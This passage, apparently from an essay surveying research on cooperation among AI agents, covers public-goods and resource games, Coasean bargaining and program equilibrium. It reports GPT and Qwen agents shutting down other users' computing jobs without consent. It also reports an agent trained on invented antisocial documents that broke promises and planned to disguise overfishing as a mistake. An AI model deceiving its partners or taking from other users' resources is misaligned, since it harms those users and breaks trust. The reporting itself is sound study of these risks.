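Cooperation often declined more when models wrote out their reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in one game when it answered at once, but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. The kind of reasoning seems to matter. After training on examples of reasoning about long-term gains, Mistral 7B cooperated more in all four games, although the examples came from only one of them. But 98% of those examples also ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather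 than to think ahead.

### Paying when it cannot help

An agent that contributes its share may be following a habit rather than responding to the situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses everything with probability p.

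If all six players pay a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is better for the group only when p is above 0.5. Even then, nobody paying is also an equilibrium, because one player cannot reach the target alone. So at high risk the game resembles a stag hunt.

The table shows how many units each player contributed to a shared pool on average. The ordinary prompt called the pool a "climate account" and told players that the group must reach its target. The other prompt used neutral words and told each player that only its own final payoff mattered.

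| Model | Ordinary prompt, no risk | Own payoff, no risk | Own payoff, 10% risk | Own payoff, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When there was no risk, paying helped nobody, but four of the five models still paid under the ordinary prompt. Neutral wording alone made little difference. Telling the players that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of these payments, except Grok's. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a fair share at high risk. When people played the original version of this game, groups reached the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%.

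Extreme caution could explain the models' behaviour at 10% risk, because a disaster leaves a player with nothing, but it can't explain paying when there is no risk. Ignorance can't fully explain that either. When asked separately which plan earned more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly for each level of risk, but they went on paying about the same amount. Their payments are weak evidence of goodwill, because an agent that pays out of habit may also pay when it should stop.

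### One agent for everyone or one each

Agents that are willing to cooperate can still fail to coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce. It compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result.

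| What the users shared | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Claude Opus 5: one each | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent | Claude Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, users shared a food order or a booking, and one made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

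Much of the gap came from poor coordination. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With shared orders, the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it arrived too late for that agent to read it before ordering. At the clinic, some agent usually knew why a patient's case was urgent, but Opus 5 agents often booked the patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

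Some agents also took from each other. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more in total, because the budget could go to more valuable jobs. A team's score can therefore go up while its members treat each other worse. This also makes the interference an imperfect match for raids on a neighbour's store, which never increase the total.

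A single agent sees every user's request, which rival firms would rarely allow. But separate agents don't have to do worse. With a lead agent that put the most valuable computing jobs first, teams of four and eight beat the single agent. At the clinic, three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent without those instructions.

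### When everyone makes the same good choice

Good information can also make coordination harder. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In the last round, nine jobs remained, and server A could complete six and server B two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down, so the researchers showed every agent a record of a successful job there.

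In four of the five models, nearly every agent then chose A, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.9 on average. If each agent had chosen A at random with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

The agents crowded together because they were copies of one model with the same information, and none could see what the others were choosing. Selfishness cannot explain this result. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of getting its job done there but would be certain to get it done at B, so everyone choosing A is not an equilibrium.

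Telling the agents how many others were competing didn't stop them from crowding onto A, but giving them different information sometimes did. When each agent also saw its own random number, with no instructions about how to use it, GPT-6.1 Sol's groups completed 7.3 jobs instead of 6. When all nine saw the same number, they completed only 5.1. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and kept choosing A. Crowding didn't reduce the number of jobs completed when there was enough capacity, either because only six jobs were left or because the agents had one more round to finish them.

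In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) also found that the results depended on capacity. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource that had room for one to six of them. In the simplest version, each agent tried at random with a probability equal to the number of places divided by seven. In more sophisticated versions, the agents ran different language models, learned from experience and sometimes formed groups. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the most sophisticated versions overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one. When there was room for more, they overloaded it less often than the simplest version, and almost never.

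The effect reverses because extra room helps the agents that formed groups but not those following the simple rule. Under the simple rule, seven agents overload two places 32% of the time and five places 36% of the time. The agents that formed groups usually split into two groups of three and one loner, and a group of three is too many for two places but fits easily into five.

The paper's title claims more than its experiment can show. The models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and "intelligence" mostly means variety and learning. The simple agents also had an unfair advantage because the designer had set their behaviour to match the number of places. However, Johnson reports that a separate study using the same game found that larger commercial models also did worse than smaller ones.

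### Who gets exploited

An agent that cooperates whatever happens can do well among other cooperators and badly elsewhere. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) showed this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered language models that are now old in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against simple rules such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The payoffs were the same as in the fishing bay. After each of the first four phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored badly lost them.

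Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, equivalent to a weight on the future of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85%, 77% and 2% of the time, roughly as the bay's threshold of 0.5 would suggest. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time, so it cooperated most in the shortest matches, where cooperating was riskiest. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. In the one with the longest matches, GPT-4o mini grew to 3 and Gemini stayed at 2. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

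Newer models can also be vulnerable to a group member that contributes too little. In the pool game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, because Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round. The Gemini agents contributed exactly what the target required, which left no margin for a shortfall. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents could make up the shortfall because they contributed slightly more than their share.

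In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested a more deliberate cheat. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described most people who use AI as out to exploit others, and put it in a simulated fishery with four ordinary copies. The lake held 100 tons of fish, and whatever the five left each month doubled, up to 100 tons. If each took 10 tons a month, the fish would last indefinitely. The agents could see each other's catches and discuss them.

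Five ordinary agents sustained the lake for 12 months in every run. None of the 15 groups that included one antisocial agent lasted that long, and they averaged 3.7 months. The antisocial agent took an average of 23 tons in the first month. It then promised to take less, but broke that promise in 82% of the following months. In one run, it planned to take 12 tons instead of the agreed 10 because it could pass off the difference as a mistake.

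One agent's overfishing in a single month could also exhaust the lake. Suppose one agent takes 23 tons in the first month, the others take 10 each, and after that all five keep to 10. The stock falls to 37 tons and recovers to 74, then falls to 24 and recovers to 48, which is less than the 50 they want in the third month. To restore the lake, all five would have to take less than 5 tons each in the second month. The ordinary agents could complain, but they could not fine the cheat or keep it off the lake.

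The result shows how much damage one antisocial agent can do when the others have no means of enforcement. It does not show that off-the-shelf models behave like that agent, because the researchers trained it to see people as exploitative. When they repeated the experiment with a different model, even groups without an antisocial agent ruined the lake half the time.

Too much trust can leave a model open to exploitation. A model trained on documents describing AI users as helpful to others was given 10 dollars to send to a partner who might return some of it. After seeing a partner exploit others ten times, it still sent 4.30 dollars on average. Oddly, it sent nothing after seeing only three such exchanges.

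### Why agents rarely sabotaged each other

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) found much less hostility. Five small models ran in a simulated economy for 30 days. They used energy whenever they wrote text, gained it by answering questions, and shut down if they ran out. In one version, any agent could use 10 units of energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did so, four times in all, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy.

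The agents' avoidance of sabotage may reflect the game more than the agents themselves. Sabotage used up a turn and made rivals poorer without making the saboteur richer, which biologists would call spite. An agent that cared only about its own energy would avoid it too. A better test would let agents gain from harming each other. In one such test, agents could shut down other users' jobs on a shared computing budget, and GPT and Qwen agents often did.

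The goal did change how the agents treated each other. Agents told to maximise their own energy never gave any away in the main experiment. Agents told to maximise the group's energy often revived others that had shut down, and some of the donors shut down as a result. Most of the donations went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned, so the giving was not very effective. The agents maximising their own energy also showed milder signs of self-interest, such as more often advising several rivals to attempt the same question, which would split the reward.

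### Why the results seem to conflict

Some models refused to help for free, while others paid and got nothing in return. Differences in the instructions explain part of this. The pool game's target and fixed number of rounds suggested paying 2 units each round. Yadav and colleagues gave agents a goal but no procedure, which left o3 free to treat the task as a negotiation. The models in the pool game were also mostly newer. In both tests, adding one or two sentences to the instructions greatly changed some models' behaviour, so neither result is evidence of a fixed character.

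The evidence on stakes looks contradictory too. In the pool game, most of the newer models paid the same whatever the risk, although the risk should have mattered. But Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that older models cooperated more in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma when the stakes were higher. The researchers multiplied every penalty by 0.1, 1 or 10, which should not have mattered because T, R and P all change in the same proportion and the multiplier cancels out of the formula for the fishing bay. Claude 3.5 Haiku nevertheless cooperated about 25 percentage points more at the higher stakes, and the size of the effect depended on the language of the prompt.

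The tournament results are also compatible with the finding that long memories harm cooperation. The agents could see up to 20 past moves, but even the longest type of match averaged only about nine rounds, so past defections had little time to build up.

Talking helped most when agents had no other way to coordinate. Without a discussion phase, competitive agents in the Energy Society chose the same question as another agent 21 times per run instead of 13. Teams of Opus 5 agents sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best result when they could send messages and 7% when they could not. At the clinic, though, Opus 5's silent teams did better than those that could talk, because they could already get much of the information they needed from shared patient notes. In the fishery, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, talking let the antisocial agent make promises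 and excuses.

### From the laboratory to the market

None of these experiments compared the same agents in a game and in a real market, and there are good reasons to doubt that their cooperation rates would carry over. Even within one game, how well a model did with copies of itself did not predict how well it did in mixed groups. Real agents also take instructions from users, who may want the lowest price or the fastest booking. Few games include contracts, refunds or lasting reputations. *Worse Together* comes closest to real use with its shared calendars and budgets, but it uses scenarios designed to make users' requests clash.

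The reasons agents fail in these tests may carry over to real use better than the failure rates do. If thousands of people use agents that run on the same model and get the same traffic report, we should expect crowding like that on server A unless something makes the agents choose differently. A direct test would rank several models by how often they break promises in games, then check whether those that break more also cancel more bookings or draw more complaints in real use.

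Behaviour will also change as people keep the agents that earn most and drop the rest. Which behaviour this favours depends on whom an agent is compared with. Suppose five players in the pool game pay 20 units each and a sixth pays 18. The pool reaches 118 and misses its target, so the players face a 90% risk of losing their remaining units. The five who paid in full can expect to keep 2 units each, and the sixth 2.2. The sixth player earns the most in the group, although paying 2 more would have met the target and left it with 20.

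Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their experiments to simulate this kind of selection. In a population of six agents, it favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than the others in its group. At 90% risk, groups of the selected models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, whose members met in changing groups, selection at medium and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in both populations. The favoured model could change when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models, so which model won matters less than the effect of population size.

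The length of a relationship also matters. In the 2025 tournaments, selection favoured constant defection when matches were very short, but cooperative strategies could survive when matches were longer. Selecting for cooperation is harder when the helper gains nothing. In the information-sharing game, an agent earned nothing by answering requests, so choosing agents by their own earnings would neither reward nor punish helping. Choosing the agent that earned more than the rest of its group would favour one that withheld information.

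## Cheaper bargaining

Besides choosing more cooperative agents, people could improve results by making deals cheaper, even if each agent works only for its own user. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that when one party's actions harm another, the two can reach an efficient result by bargaining if bargaining costs nothing. He pointed out that preventing a harm also harms someone, so he thought the law should try to avoid the more serious harm. In one of his examples, a doctor complained about noise from a confectioner's machines next door, but limiting the noise would have reduced the supply of sweets.

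In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, and a third steer would destroy crops worth 3 dollars. If the rancher has to pay for damage, keeping the steer costs him 3 dollars. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to do without the steer, so he gives up 3 dollars by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than 3 dollars, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

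Suppose a factory would gain 100 dollars by running a smoky furnace for an extra hour, and the smoke would cost each of 1,000 neighbours 8 cents. The neighbours have a right to clean air, so the factory needs their consent. Their losses add up to 80 dollars, so a deal would produce a net gain of 20 dollars. If the factory pays each neighbour 9 cents, it keeps 10 dollars and each neighbour is a cent better off. But if each negotiation takes 5 cents' worth of someone's time, all 1,000 cost 50 dollars, which is more than the deal would gain. If an AI agent can handle each negotiation for a tenth of a cent, the total is 1 dollar and the deal is worth making.

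When bargaining is expensive, the law affects what happens as well as who pays. If the factory had a right to make smoke, it would run the furnace without asking, which is the better result here. But if the smoke cost each neighbour 12 cents, or 120 dollars in all, running the furnace would do more harm than good. The neighbours would gain only 20 dollars by paying the factory 100 dollars to stop, so it wouldn't be worth spending 50 dollars to arrange the deal.

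Coase knew that transaction costs often prevent bargaining. He thought government rules might work better for problems like smoke, which affect many people, although rules also cost money and sometimes apply where they make no sense. AI strengthens the case for bargaining by making it cheaper, but it could also make rules cheaper to enforce, for example by reading smoke sensors.

### Krier's proposal

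In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes using AI agents to make such deals routine. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Everyone would have an agent that learns their preferences, such as whether they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could ask a high price for letting diesel trucks drive down their street. A delivery company's agent would then compare the fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, everyone's agents could drop the price to zero.

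Krier argues that a ban treats trivial and severe harms alike because officials can't know how much each person minds. Prices could reflect those differences. In a London neighbourhood where Krier lived, residents kept cars out at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. With AI agents, taxi drivers could pay a fee to drive through.

Agents could also help people act together. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could quickly form a coalition and name a price. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

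Krier doesn't want money to decide everything. People would have equal votes on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. The state would still enforce contracts and basic rights, and it would ban some risks outright, because someone who plans to release a deadly pathogen has no interest in bargaining.

### Congestion, hidden prices and new kinds of market

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, and to help people avoid bad phone contracts, compare more products and start negotiating a holiday rental more than a year ahead. But they are less sure that people will be better off overall, which they consider a question for research.

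One danger is congestion, because an action that takes the sender little effort can still burden everyone who receives it. Employers found this when AI made it easy to apply for jobs. In the factory example, an agent can answer an offer for a tenth of a cent, but answering offers from 10,000 companies every day would cost each neighbour 10 dollars a day. A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute website added that some transaction costs are useful signals. Charging senders could restore some of the information lost when those costs fall. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for collecting their pages.

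Sellers could also make prices harder to compare. Large price differences between sellers remain, although many economists expected the internet to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could increase these differences. If your agent finds a jacket that suits you perfectly, other jackets become poorer substitutes, so the seller can charge more for it. Sellers could also use what agents reveal about their users to charge each person a different price.

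Agents could make better market rules practical too. In deferred acceptance, each job seeker applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and employers may drop earlier applicants for better ones. When the applications stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. Job seekers can't gain by lying about their preferences. Few people would rank thousands of jobs, but an agent could do it from a description of what they want.

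These markets would need a way to check identities. Otherwise, one person could pose as a hundred neighbours and collect 9 dollars from the factory instead of 9 cents.

### Holdouts and free riders

If the factory needs everyone's consent, each neighbour can hold out for more. After the cost of the agents, the deal leaves 19 dollars to share. One neighbour could demand 10 dollars for an 8-cent loss and perhaps get it, but if two do, the deal fails. Better agents may make this worse, because software can keep haggling long after a person would give up.

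Krier suggests that neighbours pool their demands. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal went through, everyone would get the same payment. Krier argues that people would do best by being honest, because an inflated figure could make the deal fail without increasing their payment.

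This works less well when people differ. Suppose 999 neighbours would accept 8 cents, but one with asthma needs 12. An equal payment would have to be 12 cents each to satisfy everyone, or 120 dollars in total, so the factory refuses, although the losses add up to only 80.04 dollars. If the software instead paid people whatever they entered, everyone would have a reason to inflate their figure. The others could outvote the neighbour with asthma, but then she would have to breathe smoke she hadn't agreed to.

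Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim. With a 1% annual tax, a homeowner who demanded 10 million dollars to accept a new building nearby would owe 100,000 dollars a year. A tax alone would encourage people to claim too little, so such schemes usually also let anyone buy the property at the claimed price. That would be hard on people who love their homes but can't afford the tax on what the homes are worth to them. Krier would also make coalitions that block a project compensate the people who lose out when it is blocked, such as those who would have lived in the new building. But somebody would have to estimate those losses, and each side's agents would have a reason to distort the estimates.

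The opposite problem arises when the factory has the right to make smoke and each neighbour loses 12 cents from it. If everyone paid slightly more than 10 cents, they could persuade the factory to stop. But if it stops, every neighbour gets clean air, including those who didn't pay. Each would therefore rather let the others pay, and an agent that serves its user well would advise against paying.

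*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) concludes that incentives, not transaction costs, would also defeat a deal between firms to limit automation.

### Unequal wealth, rights and enforcement

Bargaining favours people with more money. A rich household might pay 20 dollars for a quiet evening and a poor one only 2, even if they dislike noise equally. Krier recognises this problem and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash.

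Krier argues that coalitions would still help poor people, who now have little say when a polluter moves in. They would probably get some compensation. But if they accepted less than richer people would, the polluter would still have a reason to build near them.

Krier also suggests giving people vouchers for AI agents, much as Sweden gives families vouchers for schools. Vouchers could reduce the losses that Zhu and colleagues found among users of weaker agents, but they would not increase how much a poor person could bid. Equal votes would help the poor more, though people would first have to agree on which things to decide by vote and which to sell.

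The law also has to say who starts with which rights. In the factory example, the neighbours get at least 80 dollars if they have a right to clean air, and nothing if the factory has a right to make smoke. Krier would start from existing law and let voters change it. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the starting rights may affect the result even when trading is free. Cheap bargaining also can't stop a government from ignoring the rights it is supposed to protect.

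A neighbour won't sue over an unpaid 9 cents, so Krier suggests that software could hold the money until both sides have done what they promised. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested enforceable deals between AI agents in a board game. Two players had to give up a chip of the right colour for each square they crossed, but one had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. In some versions, they could promise chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced those promises. In others, they first negotiated a contract that software enforced.

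The researchers found that such contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. The software could easily enforce them because it could track every move and transfer the chips itself. A contract about smoke would also need reliable smoke measurements.

### When nobody knows what the other side would accept

Two people with clear rights, reliable courts and free negotiation can still miss good deals, because each has a reason to hide how much they want one. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can rule this out.

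Imagine a skipper who wants to buy a used engine. Let v be what it is worth to her and c the least the dealer would accept, both in thousands of dollars. Each knows only their own figure, and believes that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade is worthwhile when v is greater than c, which happens half the time. If they made every worthwhile trade, the average gain, counting encounters without a trade as zero, would be

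∫₀¹ (v²/2) dv = 1/6, or about 167 dollars.

Now suppose both name a price at the same time. If the skipper's is at least as high as the dealer's, they trade at the midpoint. Each has a reason to shade their price. In the best equilibrium, when a trade is possible at all, she offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and he asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only if

v − c ≥ 1/4.

If the engine is worth 600 dollars to her and he would accept 500, she offers 483 and he asks for 583, so they miss a deal worth 100 dollars. If d is the gap v − c, the average gain is

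∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 141 dollars.

That is about 84% of the full gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure has an equilibrium with a higher average gain if both people can walk away and nobody subsidises them.

The need for a subsidy helps explain the result. A procedure could make honesty safe by charging the skipper the dealer's figure and paying the dealer the skipper's figure, because neither could improve their own price by lying. But with figures of 600 and 500, she would pay 500 dollars and he would receive 600, so someone else would have to supply the missing 100. The average subsidy would be 1/6, equal to the entire gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

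A platform that controls the only channel between buyer and seller can make things worse, because it allows fewer trades if it maximises its own profit.

| How they trade | Smallest gap at which they trade (dollars) | How often they trade | Average gain (dollars) | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's figure | 0 | 50% | 167 | 100% |
| Best procedure with private figures | 250 | 28% | 141 | 84% |
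| Platform that maximises its own profit | 500 | 12.5% | 83 | 50% |

The 84% depends on how likely each possible figure is. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the two figures are independent, the best procedure always secures at least half of the full gain, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. There would be no loss if everyone knew that the engine was worth at least 600 dollars to the skipper and that the dealer would accept 500, because they could trade at 550.

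The limit also assumes that each side correctly predicts how the other will bid. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who predict incorrectly. If each expects the other to name a random price, they shade their own prices more and trade only when the buyer values the item at least 500 dollars more than the seller does, which loses half the possible gain. If each instead expects the other to make that assumption, they shade less and get about 93% of the possible gain. AI agents that misjudge each other could therefore do worse or better than the theorem predicts.

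### What cheap negotiation can't fix

Making messages easier to send doesn't make either side's claims more believable. The dealer's agent can send a thousand offers in a second and still exaggerate the lowest price the dealer would accept.

The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before subtracting losses from delay. But only the buyer had private information, while in the theorem both sides do. The agents also took about three rounds to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 in theory. Under the paper's assumptions about losses from waiting, this delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible gains. The real loss could be much smaller if each round took only seconds. The weakest models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, so users of cheap agents would need software that checks each deal for losses.

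AI can help by finding more buyers and sellers, because a dealer who asks too much then loses the sale to another dealer. But that won't help the factory's neighbours, who can't easily swap it for another factory.

Proof could help more. If the dealer could prove the lowest price he would accept and the skipper could prove what the engine was worth to her, they could split the gain. Each would be reluctant to show proof first, because the other could then take most of the gain. They could instead both send their records to software that showed them only whether to trade and at what price.

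Shahidi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for sensitive questions. A job seeker may avoid asking about maternity leave because it might put the employer off. If every applicant's agent asked the same standard questions, asking would reveal nothing about any one applicant. Records are most useful for facts such as what a dealer paid for an engine, and can't easily show how much a neighbour minds the smell of smoke.

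### Cheap cartels

Cheaper bargaining also helps groups that take from outsiders. Suppose 1,000 landlords could each gain 20 dollars a month by agreeing to raise rents, but organising and checking the agreement would take 50 dollars' worth of each landlord's time a month, so the cartel isn't worth forming. If AI agents could do the work for 1 dollar per landlord, each landlord would gain 19 dollars a month at the tenants' expense. Each would still be tempted to undercut the others, but the agents could watch every advertised rent. Buyers in markets with many small sellers could therefore lose some of the protection they have because cartels are hard to organise. In experiments, AI agents have also kept prices high without any agreement.

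Pooling the neighbours' demands prevents individual holdouts, but their coalition could still behave like a cartel and hold out for a higher price. Suppose the neighbours lose 80 dollars in total from an hour of smoke, and know only that the hour is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 200 dollars to the factory. If they ask the factory to pay 80 dollars, it agrees whenever a deal is worthwhile, which is 60% of the time, but they gain nothing. They gain most by asking for 140 dollars, which raises their average gain to 18 dollars but cuts the chance of a deal to 30%.

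In theory, the tenants could form their own coalition and pay the landlords to give up the cartel. A ban on price-fixing means they don't have to pay for competition, so such bans become more important as cartels become easier to organise.

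## Credible promises and verification

Two sides can fail to make a deal even when they can talk freely and both know it would help them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) studied the most destructive case, in which rational leaders go to war instead of agreeing in advance on something like the division they expect the war to produce.

As in the earlier dispute between people and AI systems, the cost of fighting leaves a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose countries A and B dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would cost each of them 20. Both then prefer any deal that gives A between 30 and 70, a range as wide as the two costs added together.

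### Why leaders miss deals they would both prefer

One cause is private information. Suppose A doesn't know whether B's losses in a war would be 10 or 40. If they would be low, B will refuse any share below 40, but if they would be high, it will accept 10. A can offer 40 and keep 60 for certain. Or it can offer 10 and keep 90 if B accepts, but end up in a war worth 30 to A if B refuses. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's losses would be low, the smaller offer is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 on average, so A makes it and accepts a 20% risk of war. B could say its losses would be low, but it would say so either way, so A would learn nothing. Showing A its war plans might be more convincing, but it would also help A defeat them.

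The other cause is the commitment problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings helped the fishing firms, but they don't help the gunslingers, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later. Suppose the two countries both know that war costs each side 20 and that whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each can then expect 45 from a surprise attack, so only deals that give A between 45 and 55 are safe. If the attacker wins 75% of the time, each side wants at least 55, and no division of 100 is safe. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, but smaller ones still leave less room for agreement.

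A coming shift in power causes similar trouble, as in the earlier example of people who fight an AI side before it grows stronger. The declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later. The rising side can sometimes prevent this by giving up some of its new strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as advanced AI approaches.

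Commitment problems can also keep a bad government in place. Suppose a ruler takes 30 from an economy that produces 100, and the economy would produce 150 under an elected government. The citizens could offer the ruler a pension of 40 to step down, which would leave them with 110 instead of 70. But once the ruler has gone, they can stop paying. The ruler could instead stay and promise low taxes so that people invest, but no court could enforce that promise, just as no court could hold Olson's settled bandit to his promise. In general, people who hold political power can't credibly promise not to use it later. A company or state that expected to control superintelligence would have the same difficulty promising to share the benefits.

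Some disputes are over things that can't be divided, such as a throne. Fearon finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war, because the two sides can usually add money to the deal or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery only works if both sides can commit to accepting the result. Suppose A would win a war 90% of the time, and the countries agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, with B keeping its independence on one number. If B wins the roll, A still has the stronger army and could attack anyway. B's overall chance of staying independent would then be 1% instead of 10%, because it would have to win both the roll and the war.

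### Programs that read each other

A program's owner can show its instructions to anyone, which people can't do with their own minds. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Suppose both fishing firms submit a program that holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise sends extra boats.

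Both firms then hold back and earn 3 million dollars. A firm that submitted anything else would face a rival that sends extra boats, so it would earn at most 1 million. Holding back is therefore an equilibrium even if the firms meet only once. The firms don't need to trust each other, because neither can break its word once the programs are running.

A program that cooperates only when the other program's text exactly matches its own is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change what it does, is enough to make the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a program called FairBot, which avoids this problem by judging what the other program does. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program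 will cooperate too.

Two FairBots will both hold back, even though each first needs a proof that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let φ be the statement that both programs hold back. If a proof of φ existed, both FairBots would find it and hold back, so φ would be true. The proof system they use can verify this from their code, so it can prove that "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Löb's theorem says that any standard proof system that can prove this can also prove φ. Both programs therefore find a proof of φ and hold back. FairBot is also safe from exploitation as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

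The table shows what several programs would earn in the bay, in millions of dollars.

| Program | When it holds back | Against a copy of itself | Against one that always holds back | Against one that always races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The other program has the same text | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | It can prove that the other will hold back | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | It can also prove that the other would race against a program that always races | 3 | 5 | 1 |
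| CupodBot | It cannot prove that the other will race | 1 | 3 | 1 |

CupodBot races against its own copy, even though it sounds the most trusting. Its text is FairBot's with "hold back" and "race" swapped, so the same logic that proves two FairBots will hold back also proves that two CupodBots will race.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used this symmetry to prove what happens when a version of FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping the two actions turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never holds back against a program that races, so FairBot must be the one that races, and CupodBot holds back. A computer checked the proof as part of a library of about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents.

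A real program can't search for proofs forever. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but how high it must be is an open problem. A program can instead run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that did this would simulate each other forever, so each acts without simulating with some small probability. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

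### Tests with language models

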